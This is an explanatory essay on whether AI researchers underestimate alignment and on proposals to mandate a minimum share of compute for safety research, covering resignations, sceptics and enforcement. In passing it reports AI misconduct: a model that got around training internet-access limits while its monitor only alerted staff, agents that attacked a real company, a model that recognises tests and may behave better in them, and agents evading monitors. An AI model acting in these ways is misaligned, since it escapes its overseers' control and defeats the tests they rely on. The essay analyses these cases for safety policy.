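In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei wrote that developers don't understand how their existing models work. They can see every number inside a model, but they usually can't say why it chose one word over another. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features" (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) in one of its models, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion. Developers who can't read most of these patterns will struggle to rule out that a model has learned to deceive them, because a deceptive model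 would try to look honest. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for ways the company's alignment methods could fail, wrote on X in September 2026 that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* adds that he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

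More testing can't fully make up for the missing solution. Singh (2026) points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that tests can reveal failures but can't prove that no serious ones remain. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. That limit holds only if real use resembles the tests and the model doesn't behave better because it recognises them. GPT-6 Astra's awareness of testing makes the second condition doubtful.

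Hubinger's post doesn't fit well with some people's view that companies warn about AI to advertise how powerful their products are, since few customers or investors would be reassured to hear that a company has no plan. Amodei and OpenAI had something to promote, because Anthropic is a leader in interpretability and OpenAI was recruiting for its new team. But both were also describing an unsolved problem, and no rival has contradicted them by publishing a solution.

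### The case that researchers underestimate the difficulty

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that AI research is founded on the mistake of giving machines a fixed objective and making them better at achieving it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell also considers his colleagues' reasons for not worrying, such as that superhuman AI is too far away or that people can always switch a machine off. He thinks a little thought shows that most of these reasons are wrong, and that some researchers are defending their field instead of examining the argument.

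Russell does think the problem can be solved by building machines that are uncertain about what people want. In one of his examples, a robot is considering a hotel booking for its owner, Harriet. The robot estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books at once, the expected value is +10. If it asks first, there is a 40% chance that she dislikes the plan and switches the robot off, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she accepts a booking worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, so the robot does better by letting Harriet decide whether to switch it off.

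Russell's result depends on the robot being uncertain what the booking is worth, since a robot that was certain it was worth +10 would gain nothing by asking. It also depends on Harriet knowing what is good for her. Nobody has shown how to build the robot's kind of uncertainty reliably into a large language model, and developers still train their best models largely by rewarding high scores. His partial solution on paper may therefore leave most of the practical problem unsolved.

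Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists more than 40 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. One is that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try". They can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and he expects many of their methods to stop working on a system that could. Another is that training doesn't reliably give a system the goal it was rewarded for, much as evolution selected humans for having descendants but they still invented contraception.

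Yudkowsky also thinks most other researchers choose problems on which they can make visible progress and avoid the ones most likely to be fatal. He treats the ability to write a list like his without prompting as a sign that someone really understands alignment, and he complains that nobody else had written one.

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent training from human feedback, replied that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI could well disempower humanity permanently and that much safety research wasn't useful. But he thought Yudkowsky often treated one claim as if it established another. For example, developers may have to get the first critical try right, but that doesn't mean they can't learn from earlier failures. Christiano also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research before any system could overpower everyone, and he thought checking a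 good idea is often easier than coming up with one. He considered Yudkowsky's list mostly a collection of points that others had already made, so he didn't think it tested anyone's understanding.

Events since then fit parts of both views. AI agents have found working remedies for known alignment failures, roughly as Christiano predicted, but Astra's written reasoning now reflects what the model is doing less reliably. Neither development shows what will happen on a first critical try. Christiano's reply also doesn't mean he thinks the risk is small. Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI cites a warning from Christiano, who recently joined the company's board, that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

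Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks even Anthropic underestimates the problem. In October 2026 he wrote that its technical staff have a much greater sense of understanding and responsibility than people at other companies, but that their appreciation of the difficulties still seems "woefully insufficient". In his experience, many people at Anthropic believe that all the problems are ordinary and that the company will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals.

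Mowshowitz's impressions come largely from his own conversations, which outsiders can't check. Like survey answers, the remarks he describes are evidence of poor understanding only to someone who already thinks alignment is hard.

### What Coxon and Robinson said when they resigned

Jacob Coxon did pretraining research at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic for four months, until he resigned on 8 September 2026. In his resignation post, quoted in Hindustan Times, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood", but that the company believes no one else will act responsibly and so it has to get there first.

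Coxon and Mowshowitz seem to disagree about Anthropic, but both could be right. A researcher can fully accept that AI might kill everyone and still expect alignment to be easier than it is. Coxon's criticism of Anthropic is mainly about incentives. He told Axios that he hadn't personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He feared that pressure to move fast would lead teams to skip steps in overseeing their models. His criticism of OpenAI is closer to a claim about understanding, although people may have heard an argument many times without having "internalized" it.

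David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 major OpenAI launches, resigned a few weeks after Coxon. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote an essay for The Atlantic blaming a culture that starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he knew of no colleague who had worked on aircraft or reactor safety.

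One of Robinson's examples is the model that got around OpenAI's limits on internet access during training in September. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. That is a serious fault, but engineers can fix it without learning anything new about alignment. Joshua Achiam, the former OpenAI futurist, agreed that AI companies haven't adopted enough of what other industries know about safety. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended the company's practice of releasing models and learning from the results. He argued that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, OpenAI will have learned that from releasing them.

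Robinson also told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem. He said the obstacle is that "we don't know how," not a lack of resources or effort. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he also worries models may behave well only in tests. If he is right, devoting a larger share of resources to safety would help only to the extent that it pays for new science, rather than more chips for existing teams to repeat the same tests.

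Mowshowitz praises Robinson for speaking up but describes his worries as mundane and says he doesn't appreciate the full problem. That doesn't quite fit Robinson's statement in a radio interview that loss of control worries him most, though he thinks it is still a little way off (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). If a well-informed reader can misjudge views Robinson has already explained in public, judgements about what hundreds of Anthropic employees privately understand deserve some caution.

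Many other resignations have little to do with whether colleagues understand alignment. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because of advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). Robert O'Callahan, whose team at Google was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, thought AI was already progressing too fast. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, discusses New York Magazine's interviews with eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It concludes that they knew about the risks before they joined, but that their trust in the companies and their leaders changed.

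Sam Altman attributed the departure of so many safety researchers from OpenAI to a poor fit, telling the New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He could mean that he rejects the field's arguments or only that he dislikes its style, so the remark is better evidence of a clash of cultures than of what he understands.

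### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, thinks the systems people fear won't be built like today's. He argues that language models lack a good enough model of the world to reach human-level intelligence. He expects future systems to have one and to use it to plan how to meet objectives their designers choose, including safety limits. He has compared today's efforts to control superintelligence to worrying in 1925 about how to make jet airliners safe. Engineers made aircraft safe by improving real ones over decades, and he expects AI to become safe the same way.

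LeCun understands the arguments he rejects. In a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, Russell illustrated instrumental convergence with a robot that can't fetch coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay switched on once the coffee had arrived, and that only a very incompetent designer would leave out safeguards or a way to add new ones. The two men understood the idea in the same way but disagreed about how well designers would choose objectives and how easily they could correct a mistake.

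The incidents of 2026 count against part of LeCun's position. Agents built on language models planned and carried out an attack on a real company, so a system doesn't have to meet his standard for intelligence to cause harm. He may still be right that superintelligence needs a different design, but his design would also need objectives that omit nothing important, which is the problem Russell described.

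In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people take seriously mainly because of science fiction, and likens it to a hostile alien landing. Science fiction may well explain why the idea is so popular, but not why Hubinger, who tests alignment methods for a living, takes the risk seriously.

A better argument for the sceptics is that builders may know these systems better than their critics do. People who train models every day see which faults disappear after a small change and which keep coming back. Yudkowsky and Russell developed many of their arguments before anyone had a chatbot that could discuss ethics. Some researchers who work closely with language models have become more hopeful, as Garriga-Alonso did. However, people can know how to make a system more capable without knowing how a much more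 capable one will behave. Russell gives the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Alex Turner, who has a doctorate in alignment and has studied instrumental convergence, did safety research at Google DeepMind until he resigned over a military contract. He believes technical alignment is going better than expected, according to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. As the title indicates, he still puts the chance of disaster at 25%.

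Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who is about to become a professor at Harvard, would like less alignment research. He is relatively unworried about extinction by a rogue superintelligence and more worried that a few companies will hold enormous power. Shapira quotes him in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* as wanting to halt work on aligning superintelligent systems with "their creators' goals". Casper also supports a pause in AI development. So someone can understand alignment well and want AI development to slow down, yet oppose giving alignment a larger share of the effort.

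People who know the same things can easily reach very different conclusions. Suppose a catastrophe requires that developers build superintelligence, that it acquires harmful goals, that their safeguards fail, and that nobody stops it in time. A researcher who gives each step an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, gets 41% overall. Another who gives each step 50% gets 6%. Both could explain every step equally well. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. Nobody can test such a prediction, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* notes. Some of these experts must be badly wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which ones, or whether any of them knows something the others don't.

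### How far the testimony can be trusted

People who resign in protest are an unusual group, and even 50 of them would be less than 0.5% of the roughly 11,000 people at the four companies in Glass.ai's count. Colleagues who stay may disagree with them, or may share their fears but think they can do more good from inside.

Current staff are also less free to talk. Mowshowitz writes in another issue of thezvi that companies discourage them from discussing existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. Until 2024, OpenAI required people who left to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. It dropped the requirement after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and Kelsey Piper reported the practice for Vox. More recently, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking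 its rules on sensitive information, according to Mint. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have made others more careful. Hubinger's post shows that some current staff can still be very frank, but their colleagues' silence does not necessarily mean they are confident.

Almost everyone in the debate has something to gain. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", and Nvidia makes most of the chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. LeCun has founded a company to develop the alternative he recommends. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz owe much of their reputation to warning about AI. Coxon's warning is more credible because he left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

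The claim that nobody has a solution holds up best against these doubts. Amodei and Hubinger said so while working at Anthropic, Robinson after leaving OpenAI, and optimists such as Turner don't claim that the work is finished. The testimony that researchers underestimate the difficulty is weaker because it rests mostly on personal impressions and a prior view of how hard alignment is.

There is very little testimony that frontier researchers lack the basic concepts, but most of these witnesses worked on safety or sought out the debate, so they may have little idea what a typical capability engineer knows. Coxon is an exception because he did capability research himself, but even he describes colleagues who haven't absorbed the stakes, not colleagues who are unaware of them.

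## Proposals to require a minimum share

Companies left to themselves will do too little safety work if the people who build AI underestimate the danger, or if competition stops them from acting on it. Some researchers have therefore asked for a fixed minimum.

### The demand for a third

The best-known figure comes from *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have both won the Turing Award, and their co-authors included Stuart Russell and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. *Science* published a later version in May 2024.

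Bengio and colleagues argued that making AI systems more capable is unlikely to solve some of the problems. For example, more capable models are better at exploiting weaknesses in tests, and developers can still test large models only by trial and error. The field was also neglecting safety. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, which announced the Science version, put safety's share of AI publications at 1–3%. Bengio wanted the money spent quickly because AI was advancing much faster than the precautions, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023).

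These are good reasons to do far more safety work than companies were doing in 2023, but they don't explain why the minimum should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The 2023 paper includes no calculation to support the figure. It says only that safety funding should be "comparable" to capability funding, and one co-author, Gillian Hadfield, called a third the minimum.

*Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. In the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, Hinton complained that 99 very smart people were improving AI for every one working out how to stop it from taking over. He suggested that governments encourage companies to put "comparable resources" into preventing a takeover.

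Hinton has also recommended a share of companies' computing resources, giving 20–30% in BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) and "like a third" in an interview with CBS News. CBS News asked the AI companies it had mentioned for their actual shares, and none gave a number.

A third of a research budget and a third of all compute sound alike, but they are very different demands. The table applies each to the invented laboratory, which has 1,000 units of compute. It ignores salaries, and in the middle three rows all the extra safety compute comes from capability research:

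| Rule | Customers | Capability research | Safety | Safety as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 450 | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| A third of research compute | 450 | 367 | 183 | 33% |
| Safety equal to capability research | 450 | 275 | 275 | 50% |
| A third of all compute | 450 | 217 | 333 | 61% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 700 | 50 | 250 | 83% |

If Hinton meant a third of all compute, his "third" is stricter than a one-to-one ratio. Bengio and colleagues' demand is the mildest in the table, and it is even milder in practice because "ethical use" can include work on bias and other subjects outside alignment and control.

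### Minimums for customers and for safety

The last row comes from proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. Under these proposals, an AI company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, a tenth of the share the hypothetical laboratory uses now.

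The project's members are confident that strong limits would be good once AI can fully automate coding. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether such limits would help today, but all support a moderate trial now. One version would require that 5–20% of compute go to safety.

The customer minimum causes most of the slowdown because it forces the laboratory to cut capability research. With only the 25% safety minimum, the laboratory could take all 200 extra units from customers and leave capability research at 500. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a tenth of the compute would give about 32% of the speed. The AI Futures Project expects the safety research to contribute as much to capability as another 5% of compute would, which raises the figure to about 45%.

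A company could try to get around the customer minimum by having a customer use its models to generate training data, then buying the data. The project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what customers do with their models.

Anthropic would have to change a great deal to comply. At most 27% of its compute spending went to paying customers in the first half of 2026, although serving free users would presumably count towards the 70% too. It could probably sell the extra compute, since Gan notes that it has told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply.

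### How publication could replace a test for safety

A minimum share for safety normally requires someone to decide which experiments are safety research. The AI Futures Project wants to avoid this by making companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the compute set aside for safety. It credits the idea to Anthropic's Evan Hubinger.

Suppose a company has an idea for a training method that would make its models better at coding. If it tests the method on its safety compute, it has to publish the method, and its rivals copy it. The company therefore has a reason to test its best capability ideas on its ordinary research compute, where it can keep the results secret and gain a lead. An auditor only has to check that the company published what it ran on the safety compute, which is much easier than judging what each experiment was for.

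Publication weakens the incentive to cheat but doesn't remove it. The company has to use the safety compute anyway, so running a capability experiment on it requires no extra compute. A published method may also suit the company's own models better than its rivals'. Publication will probably keep the most valuable capability ideas out of the safety budget, but some ordinary ones will still get in.

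Publication also makes some safety research less useful. The most informative experiments use a company's newest models and training code, which it most wants to keep secret. If every experiment becomes public, researchers may have to work with older models and simplified code, and their results may not apply to the systems people are worried about. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed study of how agents evade a monitor could help someone else's agents evade it.

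The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Exceptions agreed in advance would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any capability progress was published. Once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability research, the minimum could rise to 25%.

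The exceptions require some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid, because an auditor has to decide whether a withheld result would improve capability. But the auditor only has to judge the results a company wants to withhold, not every experiment. The project describes a secret version as competitive with its own proposal. In that version, auditors would check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company gains from any capability insights.

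### Limiting risk instead of setting a share

The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be better than any fixed share if regulators could make it work. Several outside organisations would estimate the chance that a company causes an irreversible catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to keep the average estimate below a ceiling. A company that found a cheap and effective safeguard could stay below the ceiling with a small safety team, while a company with a dangerous model would have to do more safety work or slow down.

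In the project's example, the ceiling averages roughly 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30 months. A monthly ceiling therefore permits more total risk the longer the dangerous period lasts, so a regulator who slows development also needs to lower the ceiling or limit the total. The project admits that even 1% is enormously high, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

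The estimates would be hard to trust. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%, the average is 1.5% and the company breaks the limit, although two of the three think it complies. The company would then have an incentive to discredit the assessor who estimated 3%. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute minimum that applies equally to everyone.

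A fixed safety share slows progress mostly while AI capabilities are low. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with alignment. But it concedes that a ceiling on near-term risk may not encourage research that takes years to produce results. This is a good argument for combining a ceiling with a modest safety minimum, which would fund research that doesn't lower near-term risk.

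Another of the project's options would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, compared with 14 days in the rule Anthropic is trying out. The delay would give people time to find a model's faults before it helped build its successor.

Safety cases don't set a share either. The Science paper calls for governments to require them in addition to the one-third minimum, so it evidently doesn't treat spending as proof of safety.

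The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes moving resources only if automated AI research becomes dangerous enough. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with companies and outside experts to set risk thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would consider encouraging it to move people and compute out of the dangerous research. IFP doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies this step yet.

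IFP's proposal has little downside if the danger never appears. But the resources could go to customers, new applications or society's defences as well as to safety research, so safety research might gain very little. A threshold also helps only if someone notices in time that a company has crossed it. Rapid progress could leave only a few weeks to plan experiments and train people who had never worked on alignment. IFP wants the guidelines to include plans for reassigning researchers and compute, which would reduce this problem.

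The best-known calls to slow down are less specific about resources. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP describes the request as broad enough to cover many policies. According to Gan, Dario Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", argues for using the time gained for safety research.

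A company on a slower schedule could still use the extra months for capability experiments that feed into its next model. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was following Amodei's aim without a rule about compute or staff, or at least published figures.

### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money and compute. The code sets no percentage, so a company could argue that almost any amount is appropriate.

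California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing serious risks, including those from models used only internally. According to IFP, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and US law requires companies to publish very little about how they divide their compute or staff. Anthropic therefore disclosed its 6% figure voluntarily. California's law also protects whistleblowers, but an employee who reported that a safety team had too little compute might have to show a reasonable belief that the shortage created a catastrophic danger.

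The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The government would learn more from these reports about the risks than about how much effort developers put into reducing them.

IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute but opposes a law requiring it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with the results combined for the whole industry. Combined figures would protect trade secrets but would also hide which companies do the least. If three equally large companies gave 15%, 2% and 1% of their compute to safety, the industry's figure would be 6%. A regulator enforcing a minimum would need to see each company's share, even if the public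 saw only the combined figure.

### How to check a share

Total compute is the easiest part to check, because large stocks of chips are hard to hide. Gan cites research showing that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

A company can run models for its own research as well as for customers, and thousands of agents designing experiments may look much like thousands doing office work. To enforce a minimum share for customers, auditors would have to know whom each model was working for. The AI Futures Project would give auditors the access of a trusted employee, backed by heavy penalties and interviews with whistleblowers. AI systems could do some of the checking, since an auditor can wipe an AI's memory afterwards to protect the company's secrets.

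Checking the safety minimum also requires labeling every experiment as safety research or not, and company accounts may lack these labels. Chan and colleagues propose reporting compute as a percentage of all research spending, which would show what share of spending a compute minimum guarantees. If compute makes up 80% of a research budget, giving a third of the compute to safety guarantees only about 27% of the money. The company could meet the rule by giving the same few safety researchers more chips instead of hiring more people.

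Other measurements they propose would help a regulator decide whether the minimum was high enough. Companies could survey safety and capability teams about how much AI speeds up their work, or test how well AI performs on each kind of research task. If capability teams were gaining far more, a fixed share would produce less and less safety progress relative to capabilities. The surveys are cheap, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the tests would be a useful check on them.

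Chan and colleagues also want to track the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. To measure it, a company would examine a random sample of the code and analyses its agents produce, and record how many items contain defects and how carefully people had reviewed each one. If serious defects became more common while review stayed the same, the company would need more oversight, regardless of its safety share. This measure is closer to what a regulator cares about than a percentage of compute, but it is harder to compare between companies because they may disagree about what counts as a defect.

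### Objections and replies

In the Oxford announcement, Russell dismissed the complaint that regulation stifles innovation, saying that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. That is a fair answer to the general complaint, but several objections to a minimum share are more specific.

Companies could relabel existing work as safety research. To give safety a third of its research compute, the invented laboratory needs another 133 units. If it counts the 60 units it spends on training from human feedback as safety, it gets nearly halfway without changing any experiments. Publication makes relabeling less attractive because rivals would see the methods. Publication doesn't prevent safetywashing, but outside researchers could expose it more easily.

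A minimum could also waste compute. A company required to use 25% of its compute on safety might repeat a dull experiment at enormous scale, because large experiments use up the allowance with the least effort. Starting at 5% reduces this risk, and the AI Futures Project would also let companies donate the compute to outside safety organisations. At Anthropic's spending rate in the first half of 2026, 1% of its compute would be worth about $180 million a year. This is large compared with current donations to the field, so outside groups could probably find good uses for a donation well before a company ran out of ideas. Some waste would be acceptable if the compute would otherwise be used to build dangerous systems sooner.

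Foreign rivals are a more serious problem. A law can bind every developer in the United States, which addresses the fear that a careful American company will lose to a careless one, but it can't bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead. It thinks China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if its lead was about to disappear. Better security during the slowdown might lengthen the lead, since with current security China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built one.

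This reply supports a temporary slowdown better than a permanent one, and it depends on an uncertain estimate of the lead. It also conflicts with publishing safety work, which would give Chinese developers any capability insights from it. The project limits its domestic publication rule to safety research partly for this reason. A 5% safety minimum avoids most of the difficulty because it would barely slow an American company and reveal little.

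Finally, there may be too few people able to use the money. Wen and colleagues already describe alignment as short of researchers rather than ideas. The invented laboratory has 30 safety researchers for 50 units of compute. With 250 units, it would need 150 researchers to keep compute per person the same. A sudden increase in funding would probably produce many weak experiments by people new to the subject.

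But the same rule would free researchers to fill those jobs. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, the laboratory's other 170 researchers would have only 50 units left for capability work. Many of them already know how to train models and run large experiments, but they would need time to learn which safety problems matter and how a promising result can mislead them. A company that expects a 25% minimum within a few years should therefore start moving researchers to safety work well before it has to move the compute.
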